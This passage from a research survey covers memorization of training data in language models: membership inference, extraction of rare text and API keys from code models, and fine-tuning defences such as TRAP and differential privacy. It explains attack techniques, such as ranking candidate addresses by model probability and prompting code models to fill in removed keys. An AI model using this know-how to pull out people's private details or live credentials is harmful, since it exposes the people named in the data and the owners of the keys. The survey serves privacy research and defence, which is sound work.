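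A simple test returns "yes" whenever a model's accuracy on the text exceeds a threshold t. The bracket is that test's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The score is the average of this difference over all thresholds, so at least one threshold gives a difference equal to or greater than the score. In the example with eight models, the chess club's page scored 0.25, and a threshold of 0.55 separates the IN and OUT models perfectly.

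A test can succeed even when the score is low. If all IN models had an accuracy of 0.41 on some text and all OUT models 0.40, the score would be only 0.01, but a threshold between the two would never be wrong. A test's success depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation between training runs. However, finding the right threshold requires knowing how OUT models perform on that text, and an outsider has no OUT models.

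### Attacks without OUT models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks that don't need them. The simplest uses only the model's loss on the text. Three others compare that loss with another public model's loss on the text, the text's compressed size, or the model's loss on slightly altered versions of the text. The fifth uses only the probabilities of the text's least likely tokens.

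The AUC (area under the curve) measures an attack's success as the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher membership score than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, no attack exceeded 0.6 except on GitHub code. Comparison with another model worked best overall, but even for the largest model its AUC was only 0.558 on the Pile as a whole.

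Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the attacks' poor results. The models were trained on a large amount of text, with only about one pass through it, and much of the "unseen" text partly overlapped with the training data. In Wikipedia passages outside the training data, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, and in GitHub code 76.9% did. The attacks worked better on unseen texts with less overlap. Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but their unseen texts were newer than the training data, so the attacks may have detected differences in date rather than whether a text had been used in training.

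The researchers also changed a few tokens in texts from the training data. The attacks confidently classified the altered texts as absent from the training data, often more confidently than texts that were in fact absent. A negative result for one sentence about Mara Ellwood therefore doesn't show that the model never trained on the same fact in slightly different words.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

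These poor results could mean that the models store little about single texts or that the attacks are weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to find out which by using one of the strongest known attacks, which does need IN and OUT models. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on up to 20 billion tokens of web text from C4.

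Each model trained on a random half of a pool of texts, so each text had about 64 IN models and 64 OUT models among the 128 reference models. The researchers recorded the loss of every reference model on the text and fitted one normal distribution to the IN losses and another to the OUT losses. If the model under attack has loss ℓ on the text, the membership score is the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p_IN(ℓ) / p_OUT(ℓ)

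A ratio of 3 means that an IN model is three times as likely as an OUT model to have this loss. If both distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

log Λ(x) = (s / σ²) × (m − ℓ)

where m is the midpoint between the average IN loss and the average OUT loss. The symbol s is the gap between those averages, which is the text's counterfactual score measured in loss. A loss below the midpoint is evidence that the text was in the training data, and the evidence is stronger if the score is high and the loss varies little between runs. Under the same assumption, the attack ranks a random IN model above a random OUT model with probability Φ(s / (√2 σ)), the same relation as in the calculation for Hubble's biographies.

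The design resembles the 400-model experiment, but the main models made only one pass over their data, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack's AUC was above chance at every size but never reached 0.7. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. If the ratio of s to σ were the same for all texts, an AUC of 0.7 would correspond to a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

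Hayes and colleagues expected roughly equal results at all sizes, because the data grew in proportion to model size. They suggest small differences between training runs explain part of the irregular pattern. When they instead gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

Repetition raised the AUC further. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. But the second pass did not help the attack at very low false-positive rates, which matter most to someone who wants to be sure about one record.

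In the 140-million-parameter model, the texts the attack detected most easily tended to be long, to come from late in training, and to contain more rare words, as measured by TF-IDF. This is evidence that rare words are associated with a stronger trace even when a model trains on each text only once. Earlier studies of rare tokens could not show this. The evidence is about unusual vocabulary and doesn't cover facts stated once in ordinary words. For many texts, the chance of detection was close to 50% and changed with the order of the data and the model attacked.

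Even the attack's strongest results were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest likelihood ratios, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not. The test also favored the attack, because half of all the candidates were training texts. If only one candidate in 100 were a training text, evidence of the same strength would mean a probability of about 2.4% that a text had been in the training data.

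### Detected but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether they could extract the 713 texts that the membership attack had correctly identified. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The most probable of these continuations had about a one in 100,000 chance of being generated, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. They found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to the membership attack and how easily the model reproduced it.

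Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap between memorization and extraction for a famous book in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger open model. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than every comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly produce word for word within 100,000 attempts.

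However, a short secret can be easier to find by comparing probabilities than by waiting for the model to generate it. After "Mara Ellwood," the model in the earlier example gives the right address a probability of one in 100,000, and similar addresses about one in a billion. Suppose an outsider has a list of the 2,000 addresses in Eastmere and can read the model's probabilities. They can compute the probability of each address after her name, and hers will rank first. The exposure measure for canaries works in the same way. The attack requires a list of candidates and access to probabilities, which open models provide but many commercial services restrict.

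### Membership scores for single tokens

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. That bound applies to attacks that use the loss on a whole text, and personal details are usually a small part of the text. Suppose training on the chess club's page lowers the loss on the ten tokens of the address by 9.2 nats and changes nothing else. If the loss on those ten tokens varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 nats, a test on them alone ranks an IN model above an OUT model more than 99.9% of the time. If the loss on the whole page has a standard deviation of 20 nats, a test on the page does so only 63% of the time.

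Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, therefore gave each token its own membership score:

score = log [p(x) / p_ref(x)] + Σ_z p_ref(z) log [p_ref(z) / p(z)]

Here p is the probability under the model being tested, p_ref is the average probability under the reference models, x is the actual next token, and z ranges over the whole vocabulary. The first term measures how much more probable x is under the tested model than under the reference models. The second term grows as the tested model's predictions for that position diverge from the reference models' predictions in any direction, so a high score does not always mean that the model has learned x.

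One test of the method used models fine-tuned on invented records with labeled personal details. A text's average score was only weakly related to the average score of its private tokens. Two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no private tokens, and private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens. In a collection of news articles, however, names of people and titles of works of art had the highest average scores. Whether personal details leave a stronger trace than other words seems to depend on the data, but a text's average score does not reveal it in either case.

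In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) found that a few tokens can carry most of the signal about whether a record was in a model's fine-tuning data. Their attack takes the tokens in the record that the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities. The record's score is the share of these tokens that are more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the original pretrained model. An outsider could run this attack on a fine-tuned version of an open model without retraining, because the original model serves as the reference.

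On one set of synthetic clinical notes, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack based on the hardest tokens had an AUC of 0.735, while a similar comparison over whole texts had 0.675. On a second set of clinical notes the two were almost equal (0.866 and 0.864), and on film reviews the whole-text comparison did better. The hardest tokens therefore hold enough information to replace the full text in most of these tests, though their advantage is often small.

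The attack by Jawad and colleagues focuses on hard tokens, which are those the model gives a low probability. This makes sense because the gradient is largest for these tokens. But the attack chooses them after fine-tuning, so if the model has learned the house number "47" so well that it gives it a probability near one, the attack will skip it. Choosing the tokens that were hardest for the model before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

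### Extraction of text that occurs once

In an early extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-2, without any prompt, produced licences, code and other duplicated text from its training data. They also showed that models can reproduce personal identifiers. To record rarity, they called an extractable text "k-eidetic" if it occurred in at most k training documents.

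*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports how repetition in the training data relates to verbatim reproduction. The study used models whose full training data are public, including Comma (7 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (32 billion). The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents, generated ten continuations of each, and checked how often the next 50 tokens matched the original. The table groups the results by how often the full 100-token sequence occurs in the training data, with the number of prompts in brackets.

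| Model | Once | 2 to 9 times | 10 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| Olmo 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Comma reproduced much-repeated sequences about fifty times as often as sequences that occurred once, as expected given that duplication makes recitation more likely. The exact ratio means little, because the 48.5% figure comes from only 26 prompts and the contrast is much weaker in Olmo 3.

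Unique sequences still made up a large part of what Comma reproduced because there were so many of them. A rate of 0.9% over 938 prompts comes to about 84 continuations, roughly 40% of all exact matches. An outsider reading such output would therefore often come across text that occurs only once in the data.

Comma may have memorized those sequences from more than one exposure. It trained on two trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so it saw an average text more than four times. The count also covers only exact copies, and some of the sequences may have had near-duplicates. Olmo 3, which made one pass over its data, reproduced only 0.2% of unique sequences, or about two continuations out of 860.

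Barmina and colleagues also measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. When Comma was prompted with an everyday English sentence that was not in its training data, 0.9% of its outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from those data. The figure was 13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document and 17.7% when there was no prompt. Much of the unprompted text was licences, code and web templates, but 6.6% of the unprompted outputs contained a long passage whose first 50 tokens occurred exactly once in the data.

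Someone who generates text without a prompt can't choose whose record appears. The researchers did not test prompts that mention a document's topic or author without quoting it, which would be closer to a search for a particular person. They tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, though other researchers have extracted training text from deployed chat models.

### The dispute over privacy

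In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that word-for-word reproduction of pretraining data is overrated as a privacy threat. They argue that text which occurs fewer than four times poses no significant risk, because models train on huge collections in few passes and both kinds of attack have had limited success. Of the 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from 2016 to 2025 that they reviewed, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0% with leaks through AI agents.

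In one example, a research tool in ChatGPT found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People often use such details to recover passwords. A similar tool could find Mara Ellwood's address on the chess club's page even if the model had memorized nothing. This is a strong argument as long as the page is online. If the club takes the page down, a search may no longer find the address, but a model that has memorized it still contains it.

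Averages hide the few people who are most exposed. If an attack detected one record in 1,000 perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest, its AUC would be 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Tao and Shokri therefore warn against relying on the AUC and prefer to report how many training texts an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

Hayes and colleagues' results partly test this reply. A group of perfectly detectable texts should have appeared at the top of their ranking, yet 287 of the top 1,000 texts had never been in the training data, and nobody could realistically extract the others. There is little sign, then, of a hidden group at high risk for whole documents in small models trained for one epoch. But the test could easily have missed a single exposed detail in a long text, which is the case that matters for Mara Ellwood.

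The reply is much stronger for fine-tuned models, which Mireshghallah and Li also regard as a real risk. On the second set of clinical notes, Jawad and colleagues' attack identified 42.5% of the Llama model's training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Revealing membership can also do more harm with fine-tuned models, because learning that someone's record was among a clinic's files can reveal that they were a patient. The presence of a public web page in a pretraining collection reveals almost nothing about the person it mentions.

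## Credentials and identifiers in code models

A source code file may contain both a licence notice that appears in thousands of other files and an access key that appears nowhere else. An access key, or API key, is a random string that lets a program use an online service, and anyone who has it can run up costs for its owner. Programmers often publish keys by accident. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

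Much of the code around credentials and identifiers is easy to predict. Prashanth and colleagues found that the code Pythia recites is largely boilerplate for web pages. Models also reconstruct code from simple patterns more often than they do prose.

### A random key and a licence header

Each character in a hexadecimal key has 16 possible values. If all are equally likely, each character carries 4 bits, so a 40-character key carries 160 bits, or 110.9 nats. Nothing else in the training data helps to predict the key, so a model that never trained on it has an expected loss of at least 110.9 nats on it. The key's counterfactual score can therefore be very high.

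Only the sequence is rare, since every character in it is common and the file may be an ordinary settings file with many near-duplicates.

A model may store only part of the key. In Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a model stored about 17% of the bits of an identifier that appeared once. If a model stored the same share of this key, it would hold about 27 of its 160 bits. The table shows the result each measure would give in this hypothetical case.

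| Measure | Key that occurs once | Licence header in thousands of files |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Fails, with a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁰ | Succeeds from the first few words |
| Membership inference | Can show that the key was in the data | Shows that the header was in the data, but not which files |
| Counterfactual score | 27 bits, or 19 nats | About zero for any one file |
| Unintended memorization | 27 bits | About zero if the reference model knows the licence |

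*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) describes low perplexity as a widely used sign of memorization. By that standard, the model would have thoroughly memorized the header but barely memorized the key.

Partial storage is also less dangerous for a key than for an address. An outsider could find Mara Ellwood's address by ranking all 2,000 addresses in Eastmere, but there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys, which is too many to rank.

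### Keys in the output of code-completion models

A long random key is too hard to guess, so a model that outputs a real key that wasn't in the prompt almost certainly learned it in training. Researchers have used this to look for leaks, usually by removing a key from a public code file and having a model fill the gap.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) describes a test of six code-completion tools with 900 prompts covering 18 kinds of secret. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 strings in the right format for a secret, and 200 of them (7.4%) also appeared on GitHub. The researchers tested only three kinds of key to see whether they worked, all of them for sandboxes, where programmers try out a service. Two keys worked, but both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company, so they were neither secret nor rare.

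*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models on 1,200 public files, 200 for each of six kinds of credential.

| Model | Plausible secrets | Real secrets |
|---|---|---|
| StableCode-3B | 509 | 95 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 615 | 199 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 467 | 214 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 698 | 358 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 395 | 210 |

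The total of 1,076 real secrets combines those the service accepted with those a GitHub search found outside an obvious usage example, so it doesn't show how many keys were live. It also adds up the results from all five models, so a key that three models produced counts three times.

The models reproduced Stripe test keys most often, although Google keys were far more common in the public files the researchers had collected (15,123 files, against 569 for Stripe test keys). Nie and colleagues think this is because Stripe's keys are shorter and have a simpler format. But a Stripe test key has 24 random characters, about 143 bits, so no model could have produced one by chance. Programmers may instead have copied a few of Stripe's example keys into many projects. A search that rejects obvious examples would keep these keys because they look random.

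When a model reproduced a real Google key, it usually gave the first few tokens low probabilities, which rose above 0.9 by the tenth token. The code before the gap apparently did little to determine which stored key came next. The first few correct characters then identified the rest of the key, much as distinctive words did for memorized passages in GPT-Neo.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing rare text. For each of five services, they paired each of 100 keys with a different code snippet, so that each key occurred in only one record, and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. When given the code directly, the models reproduced on average 28, 30 and 44 of every 100 keys. A more elaborate method raised this to 35, 35 and 49. Results varied widely between services; when given the code directly, LLaMA-3-8B reproduced 59 of the Google keys but only 14 of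 the OpenAI keys.

A model can therefore reproduce a long random string that occurs once in its data. However, these data sets were tiny, and the models may have trained on each key many times. Most of the plausible keys were also wrong. With the better method, about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real.

Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* that the risk of a leak depends on the type of personal data, so a result for one kind of credential may not hold for passwords or email addresses.

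Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed models, using only the text the models returned. Among the examples they give, Qwen3-27B produced three keys, GPT-Codex 5.3 one and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. All six had matches on GitHub, but for ethical reasons the researchers didn't check whether any still worked. The examples show that recent models can output keys found in public code, but not how often this happens. A matched key could also be a dummy that many people copied from a tutorial.

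### Copies of the leaked keys

A leaked key is evidence about rare text only if it appeared once or a few times in the training data. None of these studies of pretrained models reports how many times a leaked key appeared there, so they don't show how often the leaks came from copied projects.

Confirmed leaks are probably more duplicated than keys in general, because researchers confirm them by searching GitHub. If a programmer published a key in one project and later deleted it, a model might reproduce it correctly, but the search would find nothing and the researchers would count the output as invented. If other people had copied the project before the deletion, the search would still find the key. Some of the "merely plausible" keys may therefore be rare keys that nobody could check.

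The only count of repeated keys comes from a different kind of data, conversations in which people asked language models for code. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 84 conversations in which users had typed real keys, but only 34 different keys, an average of about 2.5 conversations per key. Keys recurred because some people repeated the same key and prompt, so even a secret that only one person typed may appear more than once in the data.

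The leaks from pretrained models are therefore good evidence that models memorize random strings, but weak evidence that they memorize rare ones. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more informative about rare strings because the researchers controlled the number of copies.

### Fill-in-the-middle training

The number of copies a model needs to memorize a string also depends on how developers train it. Programmers often insert code in the middle of a file, so many code models learn to fill gaps. In fill-in-the-middle training, developers move a random stretch of a document to the end, and the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides of the gap, with the NLL still as the loss.

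von Arx and Dieudonné compared this with ordinary left-to-right training in their experiment on repeated book excerpts. The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable passages and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230. With few copies, the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced less. But its extraction rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, while the other model's levelled off, and at 128 copies it was slightly ahead.

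Text before the gap helped much more than text after it. Perplexity on the missing passage was 28 when all 100 tokens of context came before the gap, compared with 60 when they all came after it. Replacing the preceding text with an unrelated passage also reduced recall far more than replacing the following text.

The code models that Nie and colleagues tested reproduced 845 real keys when a standard search method used only the few lines before the missing key. They reproduced 230 when an older method also supplied the code after it. The two methods also differed in other ways, including how much code they supplied.

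Fill-in-the-middle training probably makes a model less likely to recall exactly a key that occurs once in its training data. In the model tested, it improved partial recall of passages, but a partly correct key doesn't grant access. That model's training data contained no source code, so applying this to code models is a guess.

### Natural identifiers as controls

Random strings can also provide a substitute for OUT models that takes less compute. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, studied random-looking strings that already occur in training data. Most are hashes, which are fixed-length codes that software computes from a file to identify it. A SHA-1 hash, for example, has 40 hexadecimal characters. These strings work like canaries, but nobody had to insert them. The researchers extracted 13,182 of them from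 the GitHub part of the Pile and 9,862 from the part from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

For each real identifier, they generated 127 others in the same format and placed them in the same surrounding text. These serve the same purpose as the unplanted candidates in the exposure measure. If x is the real identifier and x′ⱼ are the generated ones, then

gap = average NLL(x′ⱼ) − NLL(x)

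estimates how much training on x lowered the model's loss on it. The gap is somewhat too large, because a model that has stored x gives less probability to the alternatives in that context. For a SHA-1 hash, one could instead subtract the hash's NLL from 160 bits, which errs in the other direction, since a model that never trained on the hash can't do better than 160 bits on average. Like the Hubble figures, both versions measure the effect of all copies together.

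Rossi and colleagues report how well the loss separates real identifiers from generated ones, where 0.50 is chance.

| Model and source | Identifiers in training data | Identifiers not in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, GitHub | 0.589 | 0.504 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GitHub | 0.699 | 0.511 |
| Pythia 12B, GitHub | 0.718 | 0.511 |
| Pythia 12B, StackExchange | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| OLMo 7B, seven sources | 0.500–0.512 | 0.506 |

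The Pythia models stored something about many of the GitHub identifiers, and larger models stored more. Even the largest model's loss showed no sign that it had stored anything about the StackExchange identifiers. Identifiers from both sources are equally random, so randomness can't explain the difference.

Copying might explain why the results for code and StackExchange differ. Software projects often list the hashes of the libraries they use, so the same hash can appear in every project that uses the same version of a library. A hash in a forum question is more likely to come from one person's file. Rossi and colleagues don't report the number of copies, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the StackExchange result is the better guide to strings that occur once, and it is consistent with Hubble, where a single copy had a very slight effect.

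Even for GitHub, the test was unreliable for individual strings. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of generated identifiers, using the largest model's loss flagged only 1.9% of the real ones. But when the researchers combined several membership tests over 100 identifiers from the same source, they recognised every training source and flagged none of the held-out ones. The combined test worked even for OLMo, though its only held-out source had fewer than 100 identifiers. The generated strings must also match the real format exactly. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong letter case, the test wrongly flagged data that the model had never trained on.

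In a separate experiment, Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 identifiers of each type. Version numbers in Java code, which have about 20 digits and carry 64 bits, gave the clearest evidence of training. Hashes of 512 bits gave weaker evidence. As with the random canaries, a larger possible reduction in loss did not guarantee stronger evidence.

### Counterfactual scores for code

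None of these studies measured counterfactual memorization of code by comparing many models trained with and without each file. Zhang and colleagues left code out of their experiment, and Pappu and colleagues used a single control model for all their examples.

*Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* instead estimates how much better a model handles data it probably trained on than new data. The researchers altered inputs from 19 benchmarks and measured how eight open code models, including StarCoder and QwenCoder, reacted. On some benchmarks, StarCoder was much more sensitive to the changes than QwenCoder. But the seen and unseen inputs are different texts, so one set may simply be easier.

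The claim that models memorize rare text more than common text is therefore still untested for ordinary code. Natural identifiers would allow a partial test without retraining. Researchers could count how often each hash occurs in a public training set and check whether the gap is above zero for hashes that occur only once.

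## Private records in fine-tuning, and the defences

A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its case notes may have only a few thousand records and often trains on them several times. A detail that occurs once in those notes therefore gets far more training than a detail on one web page among trillions of tokens. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied which training choices make a model store such details, and how to prevent this without knowing in advance which words are private.

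### A score from two models

They split each data set at random into two halves and trained one model on each half in the same way. For a text in the first half, the model trained on that half is the target and the other is the reference. Each token xₜ then gets a score, the target reference advantage (TRA):

TRAₜ = log p_target(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Anything a model can learn from either half raises both probabilities and cancels out. Suppose the first half contains a note with Mara Ellwood's address. If the target model gives the ten tokens of the address a probability of one in 100,000 and the reference model gives them one in a billion, the tokens' scores add up to 9.2 nats, or 0.92 per token.

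For that note, the target is an IN model and the reference is an OUT model, so TRA is the noisy one-pair estimate of the counterfactual score mentioned earlier, measured in log-probability. The researchers computed it only on the private tokens, so the ordinary words around an address did not dilute it, as they do in a whole-document score.

The first of the three test sets was a public collection of 6,807 student essays with labelled names, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. Its publishers had replaced the real values with invented ones. The second contained synthetic files on job applicants. The model learned to copy an applicant's contact details from the file, and the test then gave it only the name and application number. The third used published clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, that occurred in one training example. The model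 learned to diagnose the patient from the case, and the test then gave it only the identifier.

The researchers measured memorization by testing how well they could tell private details in the training data from similar unseen ones. Their scale runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). To compare defences, they used the highest of four scores, including TRA.

### What made models memorize more

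The usual precaution in fine-tuning is early stopping, which uses the model saved at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In 35 experiments with the applicant files, models at that epoch assigned secret codes from their training data 2.6 times the probability they assigned unseen codes. After further training, the ratio was 112. Across the test sets, memorization kept rising until the models had trained for about ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, and then levelled off.

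Small data sets made memorization worse. With a fixed amount of training, the same ratio was about 5,500 for 20 applicants and 2.7 for 2,198. A high learning rate also made memorization worse, even when models had reached the same training loss. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best epoch.

How much the model memorized also depended on the difficulty of the task. In one version, the model had to produce a portal number that was determined from six details in the file by an unstated rule. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and stored almost nothing about individual applicants. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower the loss only by storing each applicant's number. Similarly, in the canary experiments, models hardly stored codes that they could copy.

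A secret can also be more at risk when the data around it is easy to learn from. The researchers mixed 20 examples that asked for an applicant's "favorite number", a random number that appeared nowhere in the file, into a training set of 2,000 ordinary examples. When they trained on the 20 alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, since there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept improving validation loss for about ten epochs, and the model saw the secrets again in each one. Compared with training on the 20 alone, the preference for the true numbers was 66 times as strong in the smaller of two models and 15 times as strong in the larger.

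An invented example shows why early stopping fails here. Suppose 1% of the validation examples require the model to predict a secret number. Another epoch lowers the loss on the ordinary examples by 0.05 but raises the loss on the secrets by 2, because the model has become confident about the wrong numbers. The average loss still falls by about 0.03 (0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 2), so training continues. The secrets in the validation data also belong to other people, so the loss on them doesn't measure whether the model has stored the secrets it trained on.

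The size of this effect is uncertain, since results varied by almost a factor of 100 between runs of the smaller model. In similar mixtures with clinical cases, the effect disappeared in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, because they learned the ordinary task within an epoch or two. But the essays are a natural example of the same problem, because they contain unpredictable details, such as email addresses, within predictable text. Memorization of the private details in the essays rose from the start of training.

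The researchers also trained the model in a single pass over the clinical cases, with one case per update instead of sixteen. The model memorized as much as in seventy epochs of ordinary training at the same learning rate. On the essays, where the private details are a few tokens in a long document, the model memorized less in a single pass than in ordinary training. Training on a record only once therefore does not by itself protect it if the update is large and the record consists mostly of private details.

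### A penalty on what only one half supports

Because TRA has a gradient, the training process can use it. The researchers' method, TRAP, trains the reference first, freezes it, and then trains the target with the loss

−log p_target(xₜ) + w × max(0, TRAₜ − c)

for each token, where w is the strength of the penalty and c is a threshold. Below the threshold, the token's gradient is the usual one. Above it, the penalty multiplies that gradient by 1 − w. With w = 1 the token stops contributing, and with w = 2 training pushes its probability back down.

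Suppose the reference gives a random digit a probability of 0.1, with c set to 0 and w set to 2. While the target also gives the digit 0.1 or less, training pushes its score up by the usual 1 − p, about 0.9. If the target reaches 0.2, the push becomes −0.8. A word that the reference also predicts well is still trained normally. If every token of a ten-token address stays below a threshold of 0.05, the target can give the address at most e^(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times the probability that the reference does.

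The table compares one setting of each method. In each cell, the first number is the loss on new text and the second is memorization. Chance alone can produce a memorization figure of about 0.17 on the essays and about 0.26 in the other two columns, which are based on only 20 secrets.

| Defence | Essays | Clinical cases | Rare numbers in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (10%) | 3.48, 0.62 | 2.07, 0.84 | 0.010, 0.96 |
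| Leaving a third of tokens out of the loss | 3.59, 0.52 | 2.34, 0.69 | 0.025, 0.72 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36, 0.21 | 3.11, 0.24 | 0.007, 0.51 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8, 16, 64) | 3.73, 0.17 | 3.93, 0.18 | 0.050, 0.14 |
| TRAP (w = 2, c = 0.05) | 3.55, 0.12 | 2.74, 0.33 | 0.014, 0.14 |

Without a defence, memorization on the essays was 0.71, and the model memorized the rare numbers almost perfectly. Dropout and similar remedies for overfitting had little effect, as in the early canary experiments. TRAP reduced memorization of the rare numbers to chance level and raised the loss only from 0.012 to 0.014. On the clinical cases, it raised the loss more, from 2.28 to 2.74, and some memorization remained. Differential privacy removed the memorization but also much of the improvement from fine-tuning.

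TRAP's main drawback is that the finished model learns directly from only half of the data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write that TRAP still beats the other methods when they train on all the data, but their figures for the smallest model on the essays don't support this. Plain LoRA on both halves had a loss of 3.30 and a memorization of 0.15, while the best comparable combination of LoRA and TRAP on one half had 3.37 and 0.17. They also tested only attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

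The penalty suits details that occur once. If an address occurs in both halves, the reference model also learns it, so TRA stays near zero and the penalty never applies.

### Deduplication

Deduplication, by contrast, greatly reduces recitation, as the earlier comparisons of frequent and rare strings showed, but it keeps one copy of everything. The secrets in the applicant and clinical test sets were all unique, so deduplication would not have removed any of them.

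Deduplication can turn a page with ten near-duplicates, which has a low counterfactual score, into a singleton. The page's score can then rise even though the model stores less about the text in total. A developer who tracked only counterfactual scores could mistake this improvement for a failure.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

When the loss leaves out a token, the push of 1 − p on that token disappears, so the model gets no direct training to produce it. Goldfish loss, in the second row of the table, leaves out a pseudorandom share of all tokens. To recite a 50-token passage, a model would then have to guess about 17 tokens that it was not directly trained to produce, which usually prevents exact recitation.

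Short secrets get much less protection. If the loss leaves out a third of the digits of a ten-digit number and the model stores the rest, about 2,000 (10^3.3) of the ten billion candidates remain. The number's counterfactual score could still reach 15 nats, two thirds of the original maximum. This fits the modest results in the table.

Deliberately excluding the private tokens from the loss works better, but it requires finding them, and the model can still learn to link them to the text that follows. In the clinical cases, the loss covered only the diagnosis, yet the model learned to connect it to the patient's identifier. This happens because training that raises the probability of a diagnosis also adjusts how the model processes the words before it, including the identifier. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026)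 treats personal data that appears only in the input, and is unrelated to the answer, as a separate privacy risk.

Removing a secret from the prompt is not enough, because the training loss may still include it in the answer. Besides the bank questions described earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models to read screenshots and answer with a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. When the screenshot showed the code, median exposure in a seven-billion-parameter model was only 1.39 after 128 appearances, but when they blacked out the code, exposure reached its maximum of 14.29 after four appearances. A clinic that removes phone numbers from its prompts but leaves them in the answers could therefore make memorization much worse.

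The same experiments measured exposure for codes that appeared once in a single pass. With the code hidden in the screenshot, median exposure was 4.11, which puts the true code in the top 6% of candidates. It rose to 6.99, the top 1%, when other codes in the data appeared 8 or 16 times. One appearance in fine-tuning can therefore be enough to rank the true code above most other candidates, but not enough to reveal it.

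### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a given text. This means turning an IN model into an OUT model, so the proper test is whether the model's loss on the text matches that of models trained without it. Failure to extract the text is not enough, because extraction of Mara Ellwood's address, at one in 100,000, would fail even before unlearning.

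Raising the loss too far is also a mistake. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that strong defences sometimes made training details less predictable than unseen ones, and an attacker can use that difference just as well. The greatest limit for rare text is that someone has to notice it and ask for its removal. Unlearning may therefore help a person who complains, but not people whose details nobody has found.

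### The limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) requires no list of secrets. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

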